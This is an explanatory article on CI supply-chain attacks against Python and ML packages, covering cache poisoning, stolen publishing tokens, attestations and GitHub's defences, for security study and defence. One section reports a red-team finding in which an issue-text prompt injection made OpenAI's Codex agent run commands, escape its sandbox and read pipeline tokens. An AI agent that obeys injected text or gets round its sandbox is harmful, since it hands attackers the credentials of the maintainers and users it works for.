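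An attacker who controls the release workflow can still publish. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing warns that a weakness in a registered workflow can be as bad as a stolen credential. GitHub does not give OIDC tokens to ordinary pull requests from forks, but it can give them to `pull_request_target` jobs. By default, anyone who can commit to the repository can edit the release workflow, for example to change which event triggers it.

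### What an attestation contains

An attestation relies on the same kind of identity token. The release job creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking the signature. It sends the public key and an OIDC token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The job then signs the package file and can discard the private key. Sigstore also keeps a public log of certificates and signatures, so outsiders can look for entries that should not exist.

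PyPI checks the attestation during the upload and rejects it if the signature is invalid. Its older PGP signature system lacked this check, and many signatures that maintainers uploaded turned out to be impossible to verify. PGP also required people to look after long-lived keys, which they could lose or have stolen.

Projects get attestations automatically if they publish from GitHub Actions, use trusted publishing and upload with PyPI's standard publishing step. The body of this default attestation is empty, according to PyPI's specification, but its signature and certificate together establish that the file came from a specific workflow at a specific commit and has not changed since the workflow signed it.

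Signed build records do not establish that a build was free of tampering. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations explains that a valid signature proves only that the signer had access to the workflow's identity during the build. In the earlier cache example, an attacker's altered `options.py` inserted malicious code while the image library's release job was building the package. The attestation for that package would be accurate because the registered workflow did build it. The commit was clean, but the package contains code that is not in the commit.

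deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* describes a more detailed build record, SLSA provenance, which includes information about how a workflow built the package. A cautious user could follow such a record to the workflow file and look for unsafe steps. But this would not reveal a poisoned entry in the build cache, because, as Khan pointed out, users cannot inspect the cache.

### What the records revealed about Ultralytics

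The attestations for Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 let investigators rule out a stolen PyPI API token. According to PyPI, that left only the repository and the build to examine. Each attestation also identified the exact commit, so investigators could compare the package with the right version of the source. Woodruff used the signed timestamps to support the cache-poisoning explanation.

The attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with the leftover API token, and neither version had attestations. Because the project's release workflow produced attestations automatically, their absence was a strong sign that the files had not come from that workflow.

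Only someone who checked for attestations would have noticed that they were missing. PyPI accepts files without them, and the usual installation tools did not check for them, so people could install Ultralytics 8.3.45 as easily as any other version.

### Did the attacker bypass signing?

Jocher wrote in Ultralytics' security advisory that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that nobody had bypassed it, because the project's own workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. Gooding (2024) reported in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* that PyPI also rejected Jocher's claim and said the attacker had not used any security flaw in PyPI.

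Woodruff had a stake in this argument. He worked at Trail of Bits, which did much of the development work on attestations, and PyPI thanked him by name when it introduced them. But his claims about 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were correct, and anyone could check them because the attestations were public.

Jocher's wording fits 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 a little better, since the attacker uploaded them unsigned. The attacker still did not have to defeat a protection, because PyPI lets anyone with a valid API token upload unsigned files. The distinction matters because PyPI would have had to fix a flaw in its signing, whereas only Ultralytics could secure its workflows and revoke its old token.

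In December 2024, PyPI's developers discussed making such mistakes harder by cancelling API tokens that had gone unused for some time while a project published through trusted publishing.

### TanStack and the token inside the release job

A larger attack in May 2026 showed that malicious code in a release job can do more than alter the package. On 11 May, an attacker took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. TanStack's packages are on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI, and npm has its own form of trusted publishing.

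TanStack's *Postmortem* describes an entry route much like the one at Ultralytics. A `pull_request_target` workflow ran files from the contributor's fork to check how a proposed change would affect the size of the finished code. TanStack's ordinary test workflow waited for a maintainer's approval that never came, but the size check started immediately because approval rules do not apply to `pull_request_target`. The attacker's code put altered files in the shared cache under the key that the release workflow would use. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it.

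Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned cache. The attacker's code made the tests fail, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but malicious packages appeared on npm anyway. A second merge set off a second run and produced another malicious version of each package.

The malware could publish without that step because GitHub grants `id-token: write` to a whole job. As trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* explains, GitHub gives every step in such a job the address and temporary credential needed to request an OIDC token. Any program that a step starts can use them, including one restored from a poisoned cache. Code with enough access to the machine can also read a token from the runner program's memory, and TanStack found that the attacker had done this.

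The malware used the token to authenticate to npm. GitHub had issued the token to TanStack's real release workflow on the main branch, so it matched what TanStack had registered. The token does not identify the step that requested it, so npm could not distinguish the malware from the official publishing step.

Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) reports that the malicious packages had valid SLSA provenance. The official publishing step never ran, so the malware presumably requested the signatures as well. A user who checked the signatures would have found the expected repository and workflow.

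Outside researchers identified the attack within about half an hour. TanStack considered itself lucky that the malware had broken the tests. If the tests had passed, it thought, the official step would have produced cleaner-looking packages and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

GitHub's own records also don't show which job saved a cache entry. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* notes that the audit log can record an entry's deletion but not its creation. GitHub's list of cache entries gives each one's key, branch, size and creation time. To find the job, an investigator has to compare the creation time with the workflows that were running then, and there may have been several.

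### How mistralai and guardrails-ai fit in

The TanStack malware was a self-spreading program, or worm. When someone installed an affected package, the worm collected passwords and access keys from their computer. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to publish infected versions of them. Within hours, malicious versions of two AI packages appeared on PyPI: mistralai, the official Python library for Mistral's models, and guardrails-ai, which checks the output of language models.

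The vulnerability database OSV attributes the attacks on mistralai (OSV's *MAL-2026-3608*, 2026) and guardrails-ai (OSV's *MAL-2026-3607*, 2026) to the same worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, and to a group called TeamPCP. The packages also had similar malware. On Linux, importing either one downloaded and ran a file called `transformers.pyz`. The guardrails-ai version fetched it from a domain with "tanstack" in its name, and Mistral lists that domain among the attackers' servers.

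The projects' own advisories describe different attack routes from the one in some retellings, which attribute both compromises, like TanStack's, to a poisoned cache and a stolen OIDC token.

Mistral (2026) attributed the incident to the TanStack compromise and found that it had affected a developer's device but not the company's wider infrastructure. The malicious release, 2.4.6, was on PyPI for about three hours. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that the repository had no commit, version label or release run for 2.4.6, and that the upload bypassed the project's normal release process. The attacker must have published another way, perhaps with a credential from the developer's device, although neither advisory identifies one. The release workflow could not have produced a genuine attestation for 2.4.6, so the case is more like Ultralytics 8.3.45 than TanStack.

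At guardrails-ai, the attack did pass through GitHub Actions. According to the project's explanation, summarised in Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, someone stole an employee's personal access token and used it to start workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. This exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish version 0.10.1. Stawinski and Khan obtained PyTorch's bot tokens in a similar way. Gurucul does not explain how the attacker got the employee's token, so the worm is a plausible but unconfirmed source.

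Of TanStack, Mistral and guardrails-ai, only TanStack is known to have had malicious packages published from inside its real release job. Mistral says TanStack's infection led to its own. The evidence for guardrails-ai links the malware and the attackers but doesn't explain the first step.

### What a required reviewer can stop

The guardrails-ai attacker could start workflows without a maintainer's approval. A project can make such an attack harder by putting its publishing job in a deployment environment, as PyTorch already does for its uploads. The maintainers can require one of a few named people to approve each job in that environment before it starts. They can also register the environment with PyPI, so that PyPI rejects OIDC tokens from jobs outside it.

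A reviewer requirement would probably have interrupted the release of Ultralytics 8.3.41. The attacker could edit the workflow file containing the condition that reserved publishing for Jocher. A reviewer requirement is part of the repository's settings, so only an administrator could have removed it. The job would have waited while a maintainer received a request to approve a release that nobody had planned.

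Maintainers have to configure the publishing environment on both GitHub and PyPI. GitHub recommends adding protection rules to it, because an environment has no required reviewers until someone adds them. If the maintainers forget to register the environment with PyPI, an attacker who can edit the workflow can remove the environment from the job and still publish. While investigating the Ultralytics attack, PyPI noticed that it gave no warning of this mistake, though the mistake had not affected that attack. Its developers then discussed adding an error message or an email.

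A reviewer would have been much less likely to stop 8.3.42, because Jocher started that release himself, believed it was clean, and would presumably have approved it. A reviewer can read the commit and confirm that someone intended a release, but neither check reveals that the job is about to restore a poisoned cache. Once the job is approved, malicious code in it can request an OIDC token just as the publishing step can.

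PyPI therefore recommends building the package in one job and publishing it from another. The publishing job should only fetch and upload the finished files, and it should be the only job that can request an OIDC token. Malware in the build job then cannot steal a publishing credential, as it did at TanStack. But it can still alter the package, and the publishing job will sign and upload the altered files.

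### How many projects use these protections

Attestations were still rare at the time of the Ultralytics attack. Gooding reported that about 5% of the 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages had them when PyPI introduced the feature in November 2024, and that 9% had them by 10 December.

Trusted publishing is older, but most projects had not adopted it by May 2026. That month, about 56,000 GitHub repositories linked to PyPI packages used PyPI's standard publishing step. About 22% of them had moved to trusted publishing, and the other 44,000 or so still relied on a stored API token. That larger group included the repositories of some of PyPI's most popular packages, such as the compatibility library six, with 896 million downloads a month, and the database toolkit SQLAlchemy, with 335 million.

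The 22% is a share of repositories, so an abandoned hobby project counts as much as SQLAlchemy. It also leaves out projects that publish through a workflow kept in another repository. Some of those had a good reason to keep a stored token, because trusted publishing did not yet support such workflows.

### Do installers check attestations?

PyPI checks attestations when it receives a file, but the tools that install it generally do not. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, written after a March 2026 attack on the AI package litellm, reports that two widely used installers, pip and uv, did not verify attestations automatically. Trail of Bits was working on a way to add the check to pip but had not released it.

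Installers can check a file's hash, but this only confirms that it is the file the user expected to download. In the litellm attack, someone uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI. Their hashes were valid because PyPI calculated them from the malicious files.

For now, users can look for changes in a lockfile, which lists the exact package versions that a project installs. Python's standard lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, can also record which repository and workflow published each package. When a developer updates the lockfile, a reviewer can see whether this information has changed or disappeared. Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard, recommends in snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that software check it too.

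A missing attestation means little for a package that has never had one, which is still the case for much of PyPI. It is more suspicious when earlier versions had attestations. An installer that required an attestation from the project's usual workflow could have blocked Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, but it would have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, because that workflow had published them.

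## Which defences would have stopped each attack

Installers can check attestations only after a build has finished, but most defences act earlier. The table shows how twelve of them would have affected each step of the two attacks. "Fails" means the step, as the attackers did it, would have failed even if all the earlier steps had worked. A dash means the defence would have made no difference to that step.

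| Defence | PyTorch: run code on a test machine | PyTorch: copy a later job's token | PyTorch: use it to take bot tokens and AWS keys | Ultralytics: run commands through a branch name | Ultralytics: poison the cache | Ultralytics: publish 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Ultralytics: upload 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every outsider's test run | Probably fails | – | – | – | – | – | – |
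| Ephemeral runners | – | Fails | – | – | – | – | – |
| Read-only GITHUB_TOKEN | – | – | Fails | – | – | – | – |
| Credentials in a deployment environment | – | – | Fails | – | – | 8.3.41 probably fails | Might fail |
| Branch names in environment variables | – | – | – | Fails | – | – | – |
| Release builds without caches | – | – | – | – | – | Fails | Might fail |
| Revoking unused API tokens | – | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |
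| Pinning | – | – | – | Might fail | – | Might fail | – |
| `pull_request_target` rules (December 2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Checkout step refuses fork code (June 2026) | – | – | – | Might fail | – | – | – |
| Read-only caches for untrusted triggers (June 2026) | – | – | – | – | Fails | – | – |
| `pull_request_target` blocked by default (December 2026) | – | – | – | Fails unless allowed | – | – | – |

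Only one of the twelve defences, a deployment environment, would have interfered with both attacks. Restricting the environment to protected branches would have withheld PyTorch's bot tokens and AWS keys, and requiring a reviewer's approval would probably have stopped Ultralytics 8.3.41, though not 8.3.42. GitHub acknowledged in a July 2026 overview of its security work that no single capability can stop attacks of this kind.

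### Where PyTorch could have broken the chain

If PyTorch had required approval to run workflows from the researchers' pull request, a maintainer who read it would probably have noticed the attack, because it was barely disguised. The same setting would not have protected Ultralytics, because GitHub does not apply approval rules to workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`.

Ephemeral runners, which are discarded after one job, would have stopped the researchers from waiting on a PyTorch machine for a later job with a more powerful token. PyTorch would have had to use them everywhere, because an outsider's pull request can choose its runner and the attack needs only one persistent machine. A project that rents most of its machines is most likely to keep persistent runners on the few it cannot easily replace, such as PyTorch's AMD machines. Ephemeral runners would not have stopped the Ultralytics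 attack, because a poisoned cache entry stays on GitHub's servers after the runner is gone.

If the GITHUB_TOKEN had been read-only, the researchers could still have copied it, but they could have done little with it. They needed write access to create a branch, start the weekly workflow and delete logs. Making the repository's default permissions read-only might not have been enough, because the default applies only to workflows that do not set their own permissions. If `periodic.yml` explicitly set write access, its token would have kept it. TensorFlow's fix was better targeted, because it covered the workflows that ran on self-hosted machines.

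Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub was slow to make safe settings the default. Workflow authors could limit the token's permissions from 2021, but GitHub made read-only the default only in 2023, and not for existing repositories. Houwing notes that many of the protections GitHub has added over the past year are also optional for existing organisations.

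### Where Ultralytics could have broken the chain

The first step was the easiest to fix, by putting the branch name in an environment variable. But the flaw returned in August 2024, which showed that a fix like this is easily undone when there is no automatic check.

Building releases without a cache would have kept the miner out of 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 if the attacker had used the same method. But the attacker probably held the bot's personal access token, and could have used it to add a cache to the release workflow or commit the miner to the repository. The defence is more likely to have worked for 8.3.42, because Jocher started that release from a clean repository. Without the cache, the build would most likely have produced the clean package he expected.

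Building the release without a cache might also have prevented the last two releases, but nobody has established where the attacker got the leftover PyPI token. If it came from the release job, the attacker got in through the poisoned cache, and a job that restored no cache would have kept the token safe. If it came from `format.yml`, building without a cache would have made no difference. The deployment environment is marked "might fail" in the same column because it would have kept the token away from `format.yml`, but not from an approved release job that already contained hostile code.

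Revoking Ultralytics' leftover PyPI token would have blocked both direct uploads, regardless of where the attacker found it. Revoking leftover tokens would not have helped PyTorch, because its workflows still used the tokens that the researchers took. According to GitHub's overview, enterprises have been able to revoke all of a user's credentials at once since June 2026. A similar tool could revoke the bot's GitHub token for a project in Ultralytics' position, but someone would still have to remember to revoke the PyPI token.

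The overview also describes two protections that work after the build. Since May 2026, npm maintainers have been able to require a second approval, with two-factor authentication, before an uploaded version becomes available. A similar check on PyPI would have held back Ultralytics 8.3.41, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, because no maintainer had planned those releases.

The other defence, for users, is to wait before installing new releases. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has by default waited until a release is three days old before proposing it. Each malicious Ultralytics release was on PyPI for less than 13 hours, so a project that relied on Dependabot with this delay would not have received any of them. The delay does not help someone who installs the package for the first time, or a CI job that always takes the newest version.

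### Pinning and the new lockfiles

GitHub workflows usually use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. A workflow typically refers to an action by a label like `v4`, which whoever controls the action's repository can move to different code. Pinning replaces the label with the hash of a specific commit.

Pinning is a good defence against an attacker who moves the label, but nobody moved a label in the PyTorch or Ultralytics attacks. It did help in March 2025, when attackers moved the label on tj-actions/changed-files, a step that more than 23,000 repositories used. Teams that had pinned it were unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026).

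At Ultralytics, whether pinning helped would have depended on which version of the formatting step the maintainers had pinned. A version released after the flaw was first fixed and before it was reintroduced would have blocked the malicious branch name, but a workflow pinned in October 2024 would have kept the flaw. Ultralytics also wrote the step itself, so it had little reason to hold back updates to it.

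Pinning the release build's Python packages by hash might also have helped, since the installer could perhaps have rejected an altered package from the cache. But in 2024 a cache entry could overwrite any file that the job's user account could change, possibly including the installer itself. Pinning was more useful to downstream users, because anyone who had pinned Ultralytics to version 8.3.40 or earlier never received the malicious code.

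For a long time, GitHub Actions had no lockfile like those Python projects use to record exact versions. GitHub released one for public testing on 14 October (GitHub, 2026) and made it generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans two weeks later (GitHub, 2026). A command-line tool writes a file called `actions.lock`, which records the exact commit of every step a workflow uses, including steps that other steps use. GitHub then runs those commits even if somebody moves a label to a different commit. *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026) gives an example that replaces 40-character hashes in a workflow with readable version numbers and keeps the hashes in the lockfile.

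Maintainers choose which workflows to lock, though an administrator can require lockfiles across a repository or organisation. Once a workflow is locked, GitHub requires a lockfile entry for every step it uses. GitHub warns that locking does not establish that the recorded code is safe. For Ultralytics, a lockfile would have had the same strengths and weaknesses as a pinned commit.

Lockfiles do improve on pinning in one respect. GitHub lets forks share stored code with the original repository, so a hash from an attacker's fork can look as if it belongs to the original project. The Hacker News reports that attackers used this trick in March 2026, after hijacking the security scanner Trivy, to pass off malicious code as GitHub's own checkout step. A locked commit has to exist on a branch of the source repository, which makes the trick harder. The step can still download other components while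 it runs, and the lockfile does not fix those. (The article promotes a webinar by Chainguard, which offers a catalogue of vetted steps, but the technical points do not depend on that.)

### GitHub's changes, tested on the two attacks

GitHub announced two changes in November 2025 that took effect on 8 December. `pull_request_target` jobs must now use the workflow file from the default branch, not an old copy on another branch. Deployment environments now check the reference on which the job runs, instead of the branch that the pull request came from, whose name an outsider can choose.

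Neither part would have helped Ultralytics. Its vulnerable workflow was the current version, not a forgotten copy, and the malicious branch name ran as part of a command, where environment rules have no effect.

Under the checkout rule of 18 June 2026, version 7 of the standard checkout step blocks fetching a fork's code in a `pull_request_target` job if the workflow specifies the fork as the repository to fetch, or requests the pull request's latest or merged version. According to GitHub, the rule also covers `workflow_run`, a trigger that starts one workflow after another, if a pull request triggered the earlier one. The rule does not cover `issue_comment`, unrelated repositories, or code that a workflow fetches with its own Git commands.

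GitHub set 16 July as the date for extending the change to older versions. The extension reaches workflows that use a movable label such as `v4`, so a project that had followed the advice on pinning could keep the unsafe behaviour for longer.

The checkout rule does not check branch names, and the vulnerable line was one of the workflow's own Git commands, so the rule would not have detected the Ultralytics attack. The rule might still have stopped the attack, because the workflow had to fetch the proposed code before formatting it. If the workflow fetched the code with the standard checkout step, version 7 of that step would have ended the job before the runner reached the line with the branch name.

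That protection might not have lasted. Formatting would have stopped working for every outside contributor, and the maintainers could have restored formatting with a setting called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`. The name is a clear warning only about the fork's files, so a maintainer who decided that formatting those files was safe could have turned the setting on and made the attack through the branch name possible again.

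The read-only cache rule of 26 June 2026 is the GitHub change that best fits the Ultralytics attack. GitHub now gives a job a read-only cache token if someone without write access could have triggered it and the job shares the default branch's cache. `format.yml` met both conditions. GitHub's announcement mentions script injection, another name for template injection, as a way for outsiders to reach the cache. When GitHub refuses an ordinary cache save, the job logs a warning and continues.

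This would not necessarily have protected Ultralytics, because an attacker could have used the bot's personal access token to push, and jobs triggered by a push can still write to the cache.

GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target`, set to begin on 2 December 2026, would have kept `format.yml` from running. But GitHub lets maintainers exempt individual workflow files. Ultralytics relied on `format.yml` for every outside contribution, so its maintainers would probably have exempted it.

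None of these changes would have stopped the PyTorch attack. The researchers got in through an ordinary pull request, which the checkout rule and the default block do not cover. They took nothing from a deployment environment and never used a cache. The execution rules from June 2026 are more relevant. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes them as separating write access from the ability to run workflows. In 2023 the stolen token provided both. However, GitHub does not limit manual workflow starts to maintainers by default, so PyTorch would have had to write that rule itself.

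### Codex and the cache routes that remain

Under the read-only rule, jobs that start after a push, on a schedule or by hand can still write to the default branch's cache, as can jobs started by a few other events that strangers cannot trigger. Hostile code can still get into these jobs through a malicious dependency or a stolen token. In September 2026, GitHub added a control called cache-mode. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes it as a way to give workflows only the cache access they need.

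A finding about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how an outsider might still try to reach a release through the cache. Worty and Madder published it on 11 November 2026 in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. Both work for Depi, which sells a tool for finding such routes. They had started working together about six months earlier and call this their first joint operation, so they ran their tests between about May and November 2026.

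OpenAI's public Codex repository had a workflow that used the agent to suggest labels for new issues (user bug reports). Anyone could open an issue, and the workflow passed its text to the agent. An attacker could therefore write an issue containing instructions that the agent might follow, a technique called prompt injection. It resembles template injection, except that a language model, rather than a shell, treats the attacker's text as a command.

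In the tests, the agent ran the researchers' commands. Worty and Madder then escaped the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent, and read the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and cache token from the runner's memory. They outlined an attack much like the one at TanStack, in which poisoned cache files would reach a more privileged build, and a later step would obtain an OIDC token and publish a malicious version of Codex on npm.

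Worty and Madder write that the weakness let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline", but Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, reports that Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment and did not publish a malicious version. Depi also tested the escape with a looser sandbox setting than the read-only one in OpenAI's public configuration. The whole chain therefore remains unproven against OpenAI's real setup. OpenAI replaced the agent in that workflow with a call to a model with no tools for running commands. It paid $1,000 at first, and the final amount was still under review in mid-November.

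The cache step now looks harder than Depi's description suggests. Because a stranger can open an issue, and jobs triggered by an issue run in the default branch's context, GitHub should have given such jobs a read-only cache token since 26 June. If Depi tested that step before then, GitHub has since blocked this direct way of writing to the cache. Antipov says the attack now depends on the particular workflow's permissions.

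An attacker could get around the rule if the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN can start other workflows. They could start one by hand, and that job could write to the cache. They would still have to get code into that job, for example through an input that the workflow pastes into a command, as a TensorFlow workflow did in 2023. The token's permissions made no difference to Khan's original cache attack, so they matter more under the new rule.

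### What zizmor finds and how common the flaws are

Maintainers can check for many of these weaknesses with zizmor, a free tool by Woodruff. It reads workflow files without running them, reports risky patterns, and rates each one for severity and confidence. The patterns include dangerous triggers, commands that contain text from outsiders, steps that aren't pinned to a commit, unnecessary permissions, and release jobs that restore a shared cache. A scan takes a few seconds, so a project can run one on every proposed change.

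In April 2026, an attacker used a GitHub comment to run commands in the workflows of elementary-data, a Python package for monitoring data. About ten minutes later, a malicious release was on PyPI. A zizmor scan had flagged the vulnerable line three weeks earlier, but nobody had fixed it.

The tool cannot detect anything that maintainers configure outside the workflow files, such as whether the repository's default token is read-only, whether a reviewer has to approve a release, or whether a protected branch would stop a push. The settings that mattered most at PyTorch are in this category. The files show that a job uses a self-hosted runner, but not whether anyone wipes the machine afterwards or which outsiders need approval.

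The Ultralytics vulnerability would have been easier to diagnose, but only by checking two repositories. The dangerous trigger was in the main repository's `format.yml`, and the command containing the branch name was in `ultralytics/actions`. Scanning only the main repository's workflows would have produced a warning about the trigger but not about the flaw that made it exploitable.

Zizmor has also had bugs. In September 2025, GitHub added support for YAML anchors, which let a workflow file define a piece of text once and reuse it elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* reports that zizmor crashed on some files with anchors, pointed to the wrong lines in others, and sometimes misread a value without warning. To find such problems, Trail of Bits ran zizmor on 41,253 workflow files from 6,612 popular repositories, and it crashed on 45 of the files. Only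 43 files in the whole set used anchors, but they included workflows from Bitcoin Core and the home-automation project Home Assistant. The work led to 15 accepted changes to zizmor's code.

A much larger scan, on 9–11 May 2026, used zizmor to estimate how common these patterns are among Python projects. Of the roughly 864,000 packages on PyPI, about 387,000 gave a GitHub address. These addresses pointed to 343,000 different repositories, of which about 152,000 had workflow files.

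| Finding | Repositories | Share of those with workflows |
|---|---|---|
| A release job may restore a poisoned cache | 15,371 | 10.1% |
| A dangerous trigger, such as `pull_request_target` | 7,025 | 4.6% |
| Both | 1,348 | 0.9% |

An attack like the one on Ultralytics or TanStack might have worked against the 1,348 repositories with both findings. This number is an upper bound, because a repository can have a dangerous trigger in a workflow that never runs an outsider's code, or have settings that block the attack but that zizmor cannot detect. The scan also predates GitHub's read-only cache rule, which should have closed the direct route in most of these projects without any work by their maintainers.

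The scan found the template injection pattern in about 21,000 repositories, but an outsider could control the text in only 1,396 of them. In 99 of those, the workflow used a trigger that always gives access to secrets. Ten had a job with the flaw, a writable GITHUB_TOKEN and a stored PyPI credential. Those ten were in serious danger, and their maintainers received private warnings.

The scan also missed some vulnerable projects. About a fifth of the repository addresses no longer worked, although people could still install the packages. The scan could not follow a project whose release workflow was in another repository, as mistralai's was. The count came from version 1.24.1 of zizmor. zizmor's *Release Notes* now list version 1.32.0, so a new scan could give different results even if no project had changed.

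Repeated scans of PyPI's most critical packages suggest that maintainers respond mainly to news of attacks. Between 6 and 28 April 2026, a period that included the elementary-data attack, the number of steps without a pinned commit fell from 7,446 to 6,320. Over the next two weeks, with no comparable attack in the news, it rose slightly to 6,406.

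## Whether CI is the weakest link in ML software

Calling CI the weakest link can mean that it is the easiest way for attackers to get in, that it causes the most compromises, or that a breach there does the most harm. These claims need different evidence, and one attack can support one of them while counting against another. In October 2026, for example, an attacker broke into LiteLLM, a popular Python library that connects applications to language models, using a key its developers had leaked and failed to cancel. CI played no part in the initial break-in, but the attacker later made LiteLLM's release pipeline build, sign and publish malware.

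### The argument against GitHub Actions

The argument that GitHub Actions is the weakest link in open-source software rests on a series of attacks between November 2024 and April 2026. The victims included Ultralytics, the JavaScript build tool nx, the security scanner Trivy and tj-actions/changed-files, the workflow step whose label attackers moved in March 2025. All these attacks can be traced to a workflow file. The tj-actions attack began four months earlier at SpotBugs, where a `pull_request_target` workflow built code from a stranger's fork. The attacker obtained a maintainer's personal access token this way and then reached tj-actions through one more project.

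GitHub's software worked as documented in each case. Its triggers, its shared cache and the way it pastes text into commands are convenient. The maintainers combined them dangerously, but their workflows were much like thousands of others. On this argument, GitHub's defaults are more to blame than the maintainers.

Trusted publishing adds to the concern. It improves security by removing stored tokens, but it also moves trust from thousands of maintainers' separate credentials to one platform. A package store that accepts releases from workflows is only about as safe as those workflows, so an attacker who wants to get malware onto PyPI has more reason to search workflow files for flaws than to trick a maintainer out of a password.

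Part of the argument is out of date. In spring 2026, critics could still complain that all of GitHub's planned protections were optional. GitHub has since made the cache read-only for jobs that outsiders can trigger and blocked `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories. Attacks from before those changes are therefore weaker evidence of the risk today.

### Six compromises compared

The table shows how five attacks on ML packages began and what role CI played in them. It also includes elementary-data, a data-monitoring package, as a non-ML comparison. Entries marked "unclear" are not evidence for or against CI being the weakest link.

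| Package | How the attacker first got in | What CI contributed | Credential used to publish | Time on PyPI | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton (December 2022) | Registered an unclaimed package name | Nothing | The attacker's own PyPI account | About 5 days | Sent files and system details from users' computers |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | A flawed workflow at Trivy, which LiteLLM used | Ran the malicious scanner with access to release credentials | Stored PyPI token | About 2.5 hours | Over 119,000 downloads; a breach at the data supplier Mercor |
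| lightning (April 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| elementary-data (April 2026) | A GitHub comment that a workflow ran as a command | Let the attacker in and published the release | GITHUB_TOKEN, used to start the release workflow | Unclear | Published a credential stealer; victims unclear |
| LiteLLM (October 2026) | A leaked key that nobody had revoked | Exposed more tokens, then published the release | Two stolen GitHub tokens | About 1 hour 45 minutes | About 49,000 downloads; attacker tested stolen AWS credentials |
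| agent-framework (November 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About 45 minutes | Published a credential stealer; victims unclear |

The torchtriton attack did not involve PyTorch's CI. PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions published daily, depended on a package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept the package on its own download site but had not registered the name on PyPI. On 25 December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under that name. People who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip got the malicious package because pip checked both sites and chose the PyPI version. This technique is called dependency confusion.

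The malicious code ran when a program explicitly imported the package. It collected system details and files, including SSH keys used to log in to other computers, and uploaded them. PyTorch learned of the attack on 30 December, switched to a package with a new name and reserved the old name on PyPI. Its stable releases were unaffected. The attacker did not need access to PyTorch's repository, build machines or accounts.

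The elementary-data attack is at the other extreme, because CI provided everything the attacker needed. A two-day-old GitHub account commented on an old pull request, and a workflow that responded to comments pasted the text into a command. Nobody had restricted the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN, so it could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a commit under the name of GitHub's bot and to start the release workflow, which published the malicious package without a maintainer's approval.

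The lightning and agent-framework cases provide less evidence about the causes. Lightning is a library for organising training code written in PyTorch, and agent-framework is Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* covers the attack on agent-framework of 17 November 2026. Both malicious versions ran a credential stealer whenever Python started, and the second also tried to obtain OIDC tokens from GitHub Actions jobs. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, so at its average rate about 200 would have fallen within the 45 minutes.

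Aikido, a security company, warns that the damage is worst in CI, because a job that installed either version ran the stealer with all of the job's access. But this warning is about the harm the malware did in CI, not about how the attackers got into the project.

### A security scanner next to the release credentials

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai (2026), attackers exploited Trivy's misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow and stole a personal access token. Aqua then replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers kept some that still worked. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group TeamPCP used its access to distribute malicious versions of Trivy.

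LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own CI. *Security Townhall Updates*, by two of the company's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports that every step of the pipeline shared one environment. That environment also held the long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to Docker, a service for distributing ready-to-run software images. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, and when it fetched the malicious scanner, the scanner could read the release credentials even though it did not need them.

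All this happened on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub Actions. GitHub's defaults contributed to the break-in at Trivy, but LiteLLM made a more general mistake by letting a third-party tool run where it could read the project's publishing credentials. Moving a pipeline from GitHub to another service would not fix that.

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* explains that they uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing the GitHub repository. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the main branch, so a user who read the source on GitHub would have seen nothing wrong. The same was true of the last two malicious Ultralytics releases.

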